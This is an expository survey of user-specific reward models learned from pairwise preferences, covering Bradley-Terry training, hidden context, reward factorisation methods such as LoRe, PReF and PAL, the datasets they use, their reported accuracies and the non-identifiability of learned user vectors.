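# User-specific reward models from pairwise preferences: learned user vectors and inferred user vectors

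## Pairwise reward models and why a single reward misfits differing users

A reward model gives a numerical score to an AI system's output and is usually trained on people's choices between outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers of large language models train a reward model to predict which of two responses people will choose, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. They can also skip the second step and instead have the language model write several responses and return the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling).

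A standard reward model gives each response one score, regardless of who reads it. But people want different things from the same prompt, so researchers have extended the standard model to make the score depend on the user too. Many of these extended models represent each user with a list of numbers called a user vector. Training can fit the vector directly as a set of parameters for each user, or a network can compute it from a few of the user's past choices.

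### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A pairwise comparison is a record that somebody preferred one of two responses to the same prompt. Comparisons suit qualities such as helpfulness or coherence, for which, as Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, note, direct supervision is often impractical. Write x for the prompt, A and B for the two responses, and r(x, A) for the score of A. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns scores into probabilities of choice:

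P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here σ is the logistic function. The probability is 0.5 when the two scores are equal, 0.73 when the gap is 1, and 0.90 when the gap is 2.20.

Training looks for the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, this amounts to minimising the negative log-likelihood, a sum over all comparisons:

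L = − Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the model scores response A 2.20 above response B, the loss is 0.105 when the recorded choice is A and 2.303 when it is B. Each training step raises the score of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice, so unexpected choices change the scores much more than expected ones.

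The scoring function is usually a pretrained language model with a new output layer that returns one number. Developers may train only this layer, train a small network in its place, or adjust earlier layers as well.

The loss contains only differences between scores, so adding 50 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all predicted probabilities unchanged. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two reward functions, one that scores a pair of responses 100 and 50 and another that scores them 50 and 0. Both fit a preference for the first response equally well. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, and comparing one user's score with another's is also meaningless.

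The gap between two scores reflects how consistently a person chooses. Someone who picks the detailed answer nine times in ten gets a gap of 2.20, and someone who picks it 99 times in a hundred gets 4.60. The second person may care more about detail or may just be less erratic, and comparisons alone can't show which. If a person picks the same response every time, the best-fitting gap is infinite, so many analyses add a small penalty on large scores. Poddar and colleagues found that their user-specific rewards had vastly different scales, which hampers any later training on several users' rewards at once. They replaced each raw score with the average probability that the user would prefer that output to others in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1.

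### What pooling does to two groups with opposite tastes

Suppose that every prompt has one detailed and one concise answer. Sixty per cent of users prefer detailed answers and choose them with probability 0.9. The other forty per cent prefer concise answers and choose those with probability 0.9, so they pick the detailed answer one time in ten. (Poddar and colleagues use the same contrast, without these numbers, to motivate their method.) A developer who pools the comparisons sees detailed answers win with probability

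0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals this observed share, so the shared model scores the detailed answer higher by log(0.58 / 0.42), or about 0.32. The correct gap is log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.20, for one group and about −2.20 for the other, so 0.32 is far from correct for every user.

The shared model ranks the detailed answer first for everybody, so it predicts 58% of choices correctly. It is right 90% of the time for the larger group but only 10% of the time for the smaller one. A model given each user's group would predict 90% of all choices correctly. The shared model's loss per comparison is 0.680, barely better than the 0.693 of a coin toss, while the model given the groups has a loss of 0.325. More comparisons would only estimate the 0.58 more precisely, and a larger network wouldn't help unless the prompts indicated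 who was asking.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) describe a case of evenly split preferences in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. One user prefers a formal response, another prefers a casual one, and the shared reward model gives both responses nearly the same score. These scores then don't steer the language model toward either style.

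How much accuracy a reward model loses by pooling users' preferences depends on how often the users disagree. Poddar and colleagues tested this with Pets, a synthetic dataset in which two groups of users agree on five of six kinds of comparison. They measured preference accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the user's chosen response the higher score. A shared reward model reached 94.9% on the full dataset but only 63.3% on the comparisons where the groups disagree. A model can therefore have high average accuracy without having learned anything about the differences between users.

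A single reward misfits differing users because training pools their preferences. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) traces the single-reward assumption to the Bradley-Terry model, but that model's formula only requires a score for each response. It works just as well with a separate scoring function for each person, and nearly all user-specific models use it this way.

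### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats differences between annotators as one case of "hidden context", which is any information that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Other examples are the instructions the annotator was following, the day of the week and lapses of judgement. In the paper's formal model, alternative a has utility u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. Each comparison between a and b draws z at random and picks the alternative with the higher utility under that z. The data therefore show only how often a beats b across all values of z.

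Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training on such data ranks alternatives by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory that measures the average probability that an alternative wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly from all alternatives, a scoring function that can take any shape, and a penalty on large scores. No practical reward model meets all of these assumptions, so the theorem is better read as describing a tendency of training than as predicting how a given system will behave.

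The Borda count depends mostly on how often an alternative wins, not by how much. The paper illustrates this with a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of students lose one unit of utility from the information and 20% gain ten. The average student gains 1.2 units, but the response without the information wins four comparisons in five, so the reward model learns to score that response higher.

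Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the alternatives are numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's utility is the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, it is either twice the number or zero, with equal chances, depending on z. Each alternative's expected utility therefore equals the number itself, so 1.0 is the best alternative. But 0.79 has a higher Borda count, because it would win 89% of its comparisons and 1.0 would win only 55%. The learned scores followed the Borda count closely and departed from expected utility, as expected from the theorem.

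If hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every alternative, Bradley-Terry training ranks the alternatives by expected utility, under mild conditions on the noise. A shared reward model can therefore do quite well when annotators differ only through random error. This result doesn't apply when annotators have opposite tastes, because the deviations then depend on the response and the person.

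Another theorem in the same paper shows that even with unlimited anonymous comparisons, no deterministic learning method can always recover the ordering by expected utility, because two populations can produce the same comparison data but differ in their average utilities. A better loss function on the same data therefore isn't a general remedy. Expected utility may not be the right target, and the authors warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also point out that under a Borda count, annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences, since this may shift the result in their favour.

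### Scoring with a distribution

Their own proposal, distributional preference learning (DPL), changes the output of the reward model. In place of one score, each response gets a distribution of scores, which should reflect how its utility varies with the hidden context. In one variant the distribution is a normal curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation s, both of which the network predicts for each response. The loss on a comparison in which A beat B is

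− log Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so that the fraction in brackets plays the part that the score gap plays in Bradley-Terry. The other variant places probabilities on a fixed grid of scores, and its loss adds up the probability of all combinations in which A's score exceeds B's. In either case the spread doesn't stand for a shortage of data. It should remain however many comparisons the developer collects.

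Siththaranjan and colleagues use these distributions to measure how much hidden context a dataset contains. Their measure, called r² after the similar quantity in regression, is the variance of the mean scores across responses, divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within a response's distribution. A low value indicates strong hidden context. They tested it on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The normal-curve variant gave 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the mixture. The grid variant gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both variants gave the mixture the lowest r², but the values differ between variants, so a single r² is hard to interpret without another for comparison.

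The spread is also useful for safety. Jailbreaks are prompts that draw a harmful answer out of a chatbot by making that answer look like the helpful one. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of these prompts. The grid variant of DPL did so on 32.1% when it ranked responses by their mean score, but on 13.4% when it ranked them by a pessimistic score, the 1st percentile of each distribution. Both rankings were 66.2% accurate on ordinary helpfulness comparisons, two percentage points below the standard model.

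None of this identifies which users prefer which answer. In the example of detailed and concise answers, the normal-curve variant fits the pooled data with any means and spreads whose ratio gives a probability of 0.58. It may correctly show that the detailed answer is controversial, but it still predicts a 58% chance that each user will choose that answer next. The formula also treats the two answers' scores as independent draws, so it can't represent the fact that the users who score the detailed answer high also score the concise one low.

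Poddar and colleagues observed the result on UltraFeedback-P, a dataset of simulated users with conflicting criteria. With two kinds of user, DPL reached an accuracy of 49.6% and the shared Bradley-Terry model 49.8%. Accuracy near 50% is expected because the dataset contains only pairs on which the two users disagree, so a ranking that ignores the user is right for only one of them on each pair. DPL does have the advantage of working on anonymous comparisons, whereas a method that personalises needs data that show which comparisons came from the same person.

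### A reward that depends on the user

Once the comparisons carry a user identifier, part of the hidden context can become an input. The score becomes r(x, y, z), where y is the response and z is the user vector, and the Bradley-Terry formula carries over:

P(A preferred to B | x, z) = σ(r(x, A, z) − r(x, B, z))

In the running example, a single number per user is enough. Let z be +1 for people who like detail and −1 for the others, and let the reward of the detailed answer minus that of the concise one be 2.20 × z. Each group then has its own reward gap, which raises accuracy from 58% to 90%.

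The model has to work out z from the user's own comparisons, and in this example it needs very few. A new user who picks the detailed answer once belongs to the first group with probability 0.54 / 0.58, or 93%. One who picks the concise answer belongs to the second with probability 0.36 / 0.42, or 86%. Predicting the next choice from that one observation is 82% accurate on average. This is close to a best case, because there are two known types and the question separates them cleanly. Still, the approach is attractive because when people fall into patterns that a model has learned from others, a few answers can be enough to identify which pattern a new user fits.

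Methods obtain z in two main ways.

One approach gives each user a vector of trainable parameters, called a learned user vector. Training fits all the vectors and the shared parts of the model together by minimising the usual loss. For an unseen user, whose comparisons were not used to train the shared parts, the developer freezes those parts and fits only the new vector to a few of that user's labelled comparisons, called adaptation pairs. Bose and colleagues do this with a reward of the form w · R(x, y). R, which is the same for all users, returns several scores called reward components, and the user vector w sets how much each component counts for one person. Writing rewards as weighted sums like this is called reward factorisation.

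A second network, the encoder, infers the user vector from a user's labelled pairs in one forward pass. The encoder and the reward model are trained together and have no user-specific parameters, so an unseen user needs only a few labelled pairs and no optimisation. Poddar and colleagues use an encoder that returns a probability distribution over the user vector z, and they train it with a variational objective, a standard tool for models with unobserved variables.

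*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes "personalized input" from "personalized parameter" methods. The first category includes encoders and also models that read a written description of the user. Each way of obtaining z can be used with different forms of reward. For example, Lee and colleagues keep the weighted sum of reward components but use an encoder to produce the weights.

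Both ideas have precedents. Economists have long used random-coefficient choice models, in which the weight a buyer puts on price or quality varies from person to person according to a distribution that the analyst estimates. Recommender systems use matrix factorisation, which starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, recording how much each user likes each item. Each user has compared only a few items, so most of the table is unknown. If tastes follow a few common patterns, the table is approximately the product of two much smaller ones, one with a few weights per user and one with a few scores per item, and sparse comparisons may be enough to estimate both. Bose and colleagues take their method directly from matrix factorisation, but there are too many possible prompts and responses to store scores for each item, so they train a network to compute them.

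### The datasets

Tests of these methods need comparisons grouped by user, and much of the evidence comes from simulated users. Poddar and colleagues built two datasets, Pets and UltraFeedback-P, for their own experiments. For Pets, GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals. The dataset has two groups of users, who both like birds best and rabbits least but disagree on whether they prefer dogs or cats. Every prompt is the same request to talk about a pet. To identify the user, the encoder receives one to four comparisons of dogs with cats, the only two animals the groups rank differently.

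UltraFeedback-P reuses UltraFeedback, a public collection of 64,000 response pairs with separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each simulated user ranks responses by only one of these ratings. UF-P-2 has two users, one for helpfulness and one for honesty, and drops every pair on which they agree or either rates both responses equally. UF-P-4 has one user for each of the four ratings. It drops the pairs on which all four agree and, for each user, the pairs whose responses that user rates equally. Some of the remaining pairs therefore still do not distinguish between particular users.

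PersonalLLM has 9,402 prompts with eight responses each, and scores for every response from ten existing reward models. In the version that Lee and colleagues use, a simulated user is a random set of ten weights, one for each reward model. The user's preferred response to a prompt is the one with the highest weighted score, and the rejected response is the one with the lowest. These users fit reward factorisation by construction, because each user's reward is a weighted sum of the same ten scores. A parameter α controls how much users differ. At 0.001, the most diverse setting, nearly all of a user's weight tends to fall on a single reward model, and at 0.1 it spreads more widely.

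The other two datasets record real people's preferences. Reddit TL;DR consists of forum posts, each with two candidate summaries and an annotator's choice between them. Annotators have identifiers, so researchers can treat each one as a user, and they keep only those with at least 50 annotations. These annotators supplied far more labels than an ordinary user would, so researchers cap the number used for training. In PRISM, crowdworkers held conversations with language models and scored several responses at each turn. Lee and colleagues make one comparison from each turn, pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored. They use a demographically balanced subset, while Cai and colleagues keep everyone with at least six conversations.

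| Dataset | Users | How many | Pairs from each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | Simulated | 2 groups | Drawn at random from 100 sentences per animal |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types (UF-P-2) | Simulated | 2 | About 4,000 |
| UltraFeedback-P, four types (UF-P-4) | Simulated | 4 | About 7,500 |
| PersonalLLM, as in Lee and colleagues | Simulated | 1,000 seen in training, 1,000 unseen | Seen: 45 for training, 45 for testing. Unseen: 9 for adaptation, 9 for testing |
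| Reddit TL;DR, by annotator | Real | 20 seen, 20 unseen | About 3,750 on record. Seen: 100 or 150 for training. Unseen: 50 for adaptation |
| PRISM | Real | 623 seen and 623 unseen in Lee and colleagues; 1,287 in all in Cai and colleagues | About 18 in Lee and colleagues, half of them for testing |

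## Giving each user a learned vector of parameters

A table stores each user's learned vector as a row, and the user's identifier is the row number. Each comparison in the training data updates both the shared network and the row of the user who made the choice.

One advantage of a stored vector is that it needs no encoder. An encoder has to compress the text of a user's comparisons into a short vector in a single pass, and it can lose information. With a stored vector, an optimiser searches for the values that make the user's choices most probable, and it can repeat the search when the user makes more choices. Bose and colleagues gave the encoder of Poddar and colleagues increasing numbers of labelled pairs from new users and saw little improvement. They attributed this to the encoder's inability to relearn the vector. The accuracy of their own learned vectors kept rising as they added pairs.

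Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, argue that if a user's reward is a weighted sum of fixed components, finding the weights for a new user is an ordinary logistic regression. Its loss is convex, so any minimum the optimiser reaches is as good as any other, whatever its starting point. They also point out that developers can add hand-made components for agreed qualities such as safety or factuality. Several existing methods can steer a language model by a weighted sum of rewards whose weights are set only at deployment, so a new user's vector doesn't require training a new language model.

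Barreto and colleagues concede that this makes adaptation as simple as possible but training more demanding. The developer has to fit the components and the vectors at the same time, and has no personal vector for somebody who hasn't made any comparisons yet. Even so, *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 paper on the theory of such models, treats a shared representation with user-specific linear weights as the standard model in work on personalisation.

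### The weighted sum, worked for two users

In the weighted sum w · R(x, y), suppose that one component measures detail and another measures formality. Of two responses to a prompt, the first scores 1 higher on detail and 0.5 lower on formality. User A has the vector (2, 0.5) and user B has (−1, 1), so their reward gaps are

A: 2 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 1.75

B: −1 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = −1.5

The logistic function turns these gaps into probabilities. A prefers the first response with probability 0.85, and B does so with probability 0.18.

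Suppose B picks the first response anyway. A gradient step moves B's vector in the direction of the component gaps, (1, −0.5), in proportion to the 0.82 probability the model gave to the opposite choice. With a step size of 0.1, the vector changes from (−1, 1) to about (−0.92, 0.96). If the components are still being trained, the step also changes the shared network in proportion to B's weights, lowering the detail gap and raising the formality gap so that the first response scores higher for someone with B's tastes.

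Fitting a new user changes only that user's vector, but in joint training the updates to the user vectors depend on the network's current weights, and the network's updates depend on the current vectors. If the user vectors all start at zero, the network's initial gradient is zero. The loss is not convex in the vectors and weights together, so different starting values can lead to different solutions, some of them poor.

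### Fitting components and weights together

Bose and colleagues keep the joint problem small. Their method, LoRe, takes a pretrained reward model, freezes it and uses the 4,096 numbers in the layer before its output as an embedding e(x, y) of the prompt and response. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) writes the resulting reward compactly as

r = e(x, y)ᵀ V w

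where V is a matrix with 4,096 rows and K columns. Each column is a direction in the embedding space, and a response's score on that component is its position along the direction. All users share V, and each user adds just K numbers. Bose and colleagues also describe versions that replace V with a small network or adjust the earlier layers, but they use the linear one in their experiments.

The joint training loss averages over each user's comparisons and then sums over users, which keeps a user with many comparisons from dominating the components. The weights in each vector, including those for unseen users, must be non-negative and sum to 1. With V fixed, fitting an unseen user's weights is a convex problem.

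The constraint on the weights makes every user's reward a weighted average of the components. It rules out user B's weight of −1 on detail, so the model would need another component that rewards brevity. The constraint also fixes the total weight, so LoRe can't represent a more decisive user by scaling up the weights. Instead, the components must produce reward gaps between responses that are large enough for the most decisive user, and LoRe represents a less decisive user with a mixture of components that partly cancel.

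The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues uses the same weighted sum without this constraint. They replace the final layer of a language model with one output per component, then train the entire network together with a vector of weights for each rater. Weights can have any sign or size, so the same component can be used for people who like a quality and people who dislike it. With too many components, each rater could in effect get a separate reward model, and the components would capture little that a new user might share. The main safeguard is to limit the number of components or to regularise. For a new user, the developer freezes the network and fits only that user's weights, by logistic regression.

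Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) arrived at the same architecture at about the same time in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and paid the most attention to the joint optimisation. Their method, PReF, starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. An entry is 1 if the user preferred the first response and 0 if they preferred the second. PReF models the probability of a 1 for user i and pair m as σ(wᵢ · Δₘ), where Δₘ lists the component gaps of that pair.

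If these probabilities were known, the inverse of the logistic function would turn them into reward gaps, and the table of gaps would be exactly the product of a table of user weights and a table of component gaps. Finding the two factors would then be standard matrix factorisation. In reality each user gives only one yes-or-no answer per pair and most entries are missing. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore proceed in two steps:

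1. They apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to the table of answers. SVD splits a table into a sum of simple patterns, each made of one number per user and one number per pair, and orders the patterns by how much of the table they account for. The K strongest patterns provide rough starting values for the user vectors and the component gaps.
2. They train the network and the vectors from that start by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on the squared length of the user vectors. Without the penalty, they found that either the vectors or the components tended to grow large, which hurt later performance.

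Replacing the SVD initialization with random values made results vary much more between training runs, especially for new users. Removing the penalty also increased the variation. After training, PReF fits a new user's vector by logistic regression with the same kind of penalty, using pairs it selects to be informative.

Initializing with SVD requires many users to judge the same pairs, and few datasets have this overlap. The real PRISM data doesn't, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models simulate users and add judgements until each prompt had 50. They describe the lack of overlapping human annotations as the main obstacle to learning components from real data.

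A developer can also train the user weights and the scoring network in turns, as *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does for image generation. The method alternates between fitting each user's weights with the network fixed and updating the network with the weights fixed. One version writes each user's vector as G + b, where G is shared by all users and b is a penalized personal deviation. The penalty keeps the vector of a user with few comparisons close to G, whereas PReF's penalty pulls such a user towards having no preferences.

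### Ideal points and prototypes

A weighted sum implies that if a user likes formality, more is always better, but people may want a moderate amount. The ideal point model, proposed by the psychologist Clyde Coombs, places users and alternatives in the same space and predicts that each user will prefer the closer of two alternatives. If a user's ideal formality is 0.4, the model predicts that they will prefer a response at 0.3 to one at 0.9.

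Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, build a reward model on this idea. In their model A, a small network f maps responses and users into a common space, and the reward falls with squared distance:

r(x, y) = − ‖f(x, y) − f(a)‖²

Here a is the user's ideal point. Storing a separate ideal point for each user would take many parameters, so all users share K prototype points, and each user's ideal point is a weighted average of them. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, as in LoRe. The prototypes and weights are initialized randomly and trained jointly with f.

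The ideal-point score, −‖f(x, y) − f(a)‖², is close to a weighted sum. Expanding the square gives −‖f(x, y)‖² + 2 f(a) · f(x, y) − ‖f(a)‖². The last term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in any comparison. Only the middle term depends on both the user and the response, and it is linear in f(a). The first term, which a weighted sum lacks, is the same for all users. It penalizes responses far from the origin, which allows a moderate amount of a quality to be best.

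In model B, the ideal point depends on the prompt, so the same person can want formality in a job application but not in a birthday message. Each prototype is now a function that takes a prompt and returns a point. The reward is the inner product of the user's point and the response. Bose and colleagues show that this reward is a special case of their own weighted sum.

For an unseen user, Chen and colleagues keep the networks and prototypes fixed and fit only the weights to a few comparisons. They can also skip the fit and place the user at the average of the seen users. With the usual logistic loss, the fit is convex in model B but generally not in model A, because model A passes the weighted average of prototypes through the network f before computing the reward. Later evaluations don't always use the same version of PAL. For instance, *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for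 Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) implements it with an inner product instead of a distance.

### A learned vector inside the language model

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, also look up a vector by the user's identifier, but feed it to the language model that writes the responses. In their method, P-RLHF, each user has an embedding made of several rows, each as wide as the model's representation of one token (a word or part of a word). The model reads these rows before the prompt as if they were extra tokens, a technique called soft prompting. If the developer has a written description of the user, the model reads that too.

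Li and colleagues describe two ways to build the embedding. The first adds a personal offset to an embedding shared by all users. The second stores K weights for each user and uses them to compute the embedding as a weighted sum of K shared cluster centres. The second method needs far fewer parameters per user, because an offset of ten token-sized rows can contain tens of thousands of numbers.

P-RLHF builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO defines a response's reward as the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model, times a scaling factor, and puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss. Li and colleagues compute the loss twice for each comparison, once with the user's own embedding and once with the generic one. They minimise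 a weighted average of the two, so the generic embedding learns from every user's choices.

For an unseen user, P-RLHF uses the generic embedding, plus any written description of the user. The authors expect a model with only the generic embedding to behave much like one trained without personalisation. P-RLHF can therefore give a usable response before a new user has made any comparisons, but it doesn't include the small fitting step needed to learn a personal vector from later comparisons.

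| Design | Shared by all users | Stored for each user | Constraint on the stored numbers | How it handles an unseen user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe, by Bose and colleagues | Map from frozen embeddings to K components | K weights | Non-negative, sum to 1 | Fits the weights with the map fixed |
| Reward-feature model, by Barreto and colleagues | Language model with K outputs | K weights | None | Logistic regression on fixed components |
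| PReF, by Shenfeld and colleagues | Language model with K outputs | K weights | Any values, with a penalty on squared length | Logistic regression with the same penalty |
| PAL, by Chen and colleagues | Mapping network and K prototypes | K weights | Non-negative, sum to 1 | Fits the weights, or uses the average of seen users |
| P-RLHF, by Li and colleagues | Language model and generic embedding or cluster centres | An offset or K weights | None | Uses the generic embedding and any written description |

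### Tests with simulated tastes

The largest gains come from data in which the experimenters created the disagreement between users. Chen and colleagues added colour filters to a public dataset of people's choices between generated images, so that two groups of users preferred different filters. With the largest share of filtered pairs they tested, PAL correctly predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a shared reward model.

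Li and colleagues took the ten most prolific annotators from Reddit TL;DR and replaced their choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. After training, P-RLHF wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three, although the training data contained no empty summaries. Li and colleagues count this as correct, since a user who always picks the shorter text has an infinite reward gap in favour of brevity. The result is evidence that the embedding captured the difference between the two groups. It also shows how far a reward can extrapolate beyond the choices it was trained on, because a real person who likes short summaries doesn't want an empty one.

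Barreto and colleagues made the task harder by giving their simulated raters many tastes at once. They computed 13 properties of each response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and each rater either liked or disliked each property, which allows 8,192 different raters. The reward-feature model was trained only on the raters' choices in about 61,000 UltraFeedback comparisons and learned its own components from them. It then adapted to each of 500 new raters from ten comparisons and predicted about 70% of their other choices.

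One of their baselines isolates the value of training with user identities. They took a shared reward model trained on pooled choices and fit a new final layer to each new rater, using the same form of fit as in the reward-feature model. This did no better than the shared model without adaptation, so the network trained on pooled choices evidently hadn't kept the information needed to tell these raters apart. They also gave the ten comparisons to Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o as examples in a prompt. Both performed at chance, but both models date from 2024 and much stronger ones now exist.

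LoRe's main test is PersonalLLM, where each unseen user supplied nine adaptation pairs. LoRe's overall accuracy was 93.8% in the most diverse setting, against 86.4% for the shared model, and 96.0% against 93.2% in the least diverse setting. The shared model does well even with diverse users because each test pair contrasts a user's highest-scored and lowest-scored responses, and the ten reward models behind the simulated users presumably rank many of these pairs the same way.

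Lee and colleagues didn't reproduce this result when they ran LoRe on PersonalLLM to compare it with their own method. LoRe was less accurate than the shared model in all three settings, with 89.0% against 90.4% in the most diverse one. PAL and PReF were also less accurate overall, though PReF clearly beat the shared model on seen users in the two more diverse settings. In both papers, the most accurate method was the one the paper proposed. The untrained reference model's accuracy was 77.3% in Bose and colleagues' most diverse setting and 58.8% in Lee and colleagues', so the two experiments probably started from different embeddings or tested on different pairs. The advantage of a learned vector over a single shared reward seems to depend a good deal on such choices, even on data that fit reward factorisation by construction.

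Comparisons with encoders are just as mixed. Shenfeld and colleagues simulated 84 users, each with two traits, such as a preference for concise or formal responses. With five answers from a new user, PReF scored 77% and the encoder of Poddar and colleagues 78%. With 20 answers, PReF scored 85%, the encoder 80% and PAL 61%. (The paper calls these figures win rates in one place and a measure of prediction quality in another.) Supporters of learned vectors expect this pattern, in which the encoder levels off while the fit keeps improving. But when Barreto and colleagues predicted new choices by users seen in training on UltraFeedback, their model scored 61.6% and the encoder 61.5%. In a 2026 comparison, *Rethinking Personalized Generation* reports that the encoder was the strongest of the reward-factorisation baselines, which included PAL, PReF and LoRe. It measured how closely the best of 64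 generated texts matched the words of a reference text, which is quite different from measuring how well a model predicts a user's choices.

### Tests with real people

The gains are smaller on real choices. On Reddit TL;DR, with 100 comparisons from each seen annotator, Bose and colleagues' LoRe reached 65.6% accuracy, against 60.0% for the shared model. With 150 comparisons each, LoRe reached 66.5% and the shared model 63.7%, so LoRe's advantage fell from 5.6 percentage points to 2.8. On PRISM, where users had about four training examples each, LoRe reached 71.0% and the shared model 62.5%.

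Chen and colleagues found almost no benefit from personalizing the reward on TL;DR. PAL predicted 59.3% of seen users' choices with one prototype, which amounts to a shared reward, and 59.7% with five. They attribute this to the annotators following a strict rubric and keeping their jobs only if they agreed with the researchers often enough. If so, there was little difference between users for any vector to capture, and LoRe's larger gain on the same source is harder to explain.

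Shenfeld and colleagues ran the only one of these studies in which new people judged personalised responses. Each of their 28 volunteers compared 30 pairs of responses. PReF learned each volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices, using components it had learned from simulated users. In the other 15 pairs, one response came from GPT-4o and the other was a version adapted to the volunteer. Volunteers chose the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%), which is encouraging given that the components were learned without any human choices. But the study didn't test responses adapted to somebody else, so some of the preference may reflect changes that most people would have liked.

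Li and colleagues tested P-RLHF on PRISM with GPT-4o standing in for the users, judging from what each person had said about themselves and about other responses. GPT-4o preferred the personalised model to one trained with ordinary DPO in 61.8% to 65.8% of cases, depending on the form of the embedding. Both models had the users' written descriptions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the stored embeddings. But the sample had only 76 responses, and ties counted as wins for both sides. The best and worst forms of embedding differ by three responses, which is too few to support Li and colleagues' conclusion that cluster centres work best for large groups of users. Without the written descriptions, the personalised model's win rate fell to 51.3% on the same users, although it was 65.4% in a larger sample of 70 users.

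### Reading a user vector as a description of a person

In the worked example, user A's vector, (2, 0.5), means that A cares a lot about detail and a little about formality, because the components had known meanings. The vectors in a trained model can't be read this way, because nobody specifies what each component should measure and the data don't determine it.

The reason is a property of all products of two tables. Take any invertible K × K matrix M, replace the components R with M R, and replace each user's weights wᵀ with wᵀM⁻¹. Then

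(wᵀM⁻¹)(M R) = wᵀR

Every reward and every predicted probability stays the same. Shenfeld and colleagues state this ambiguity explicitly and attribute the runaway vectors in their training to it. Collecting more comparisons can't remove the ambiguity, because the two versions of the model predict the same probabilities for every possible comparison.

If we replace detail and formality with two new components, detail plus formality and detail minus formality, user A's vector becomes (1.25, 0.75) and user B's becomes (0, −1). The two responses now differ by 0.5 on the first component and 1.5 on the second, so the reward gaps are still 1.75 and −1.5. The new description is exactly as accurate as the old one, but B, who had equally large weights on detail and formality, now appears indifferent to detail plus formality.

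The ambiguity also affects how similar two users look. Similarity is often measured by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. For A and B it is −0.51, so their tastes seem somewhat opposed. If detail is instead measured in units a tenth as large, every detail score becomes ten times higher and every weight on detail ten times smaller. The vectors become (0.2, 0.5) and (−0.1, 1), and the cosine rises to 0.89. A developer who grouped users by their vectors could therefore put A and B in different groups after one training run and in the same group after another, even if both runs produced identical predictions.

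Constraints rule out some of the equivalent solutions, but not all of them. PReF's penalty on the length of user vectors discourages extreme scales, but rotating the components and the user vectors together leaves every length unchanged. The non-negative weights in LoRe and PAL rule out most rotations, but the components can still move further apart while the weights move closer together. For example, if two components have gaps of 2.20 and −2.20 on a pair of responses, a user with a gap of 2.20 has all their weight on the first component. If the components have gaps of 4.40 and −4.40, the same user has weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and appears to have mixed tastes.

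Developers can label the learned components after training. Shenfeld and colleagues took the responses with the highest and lowest scores on each component and asked GPT-4 to describe the contrast. This produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal", and several matched the traits they had given their simulated users. Each label describes a component from one training run, and a new run may divide the same tastes differently. *Reward Basis Decomposition* instead separates what users have in common from where they differ before interpreting either part. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-made components, whose meanings are known from the start. However, the weight on a hand-made component still depends on which learned components accompany it, because they may partly measure the same thing.

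The reward is much better determined than its two factors. Only a constant added to every score is undetermined, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) notes. Two users' rewards for a fixed set of responses can therefore be compared using the differences between the responses' scores, whichever components the training run found. In the example, A prefers the more detailed response and B the less detailed one under all three sets of coordinates.

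## Inferring the user vector with an encoder

A learned user vector is available only after an optimiser has fitted it to that user's comparisons. An encoder avoids this fitting for each user by computing the vector directly from their labelled pairs.

An encoder has the same number of parameters however many users it serves. It infers a new user's vector without running an optimiser, so there is no learning rate to set and no risk of optimisation driving the weights to extremes after five one-sided answers. When the user makes another choice, the system adds the new pair to the input and runs the encoder again.

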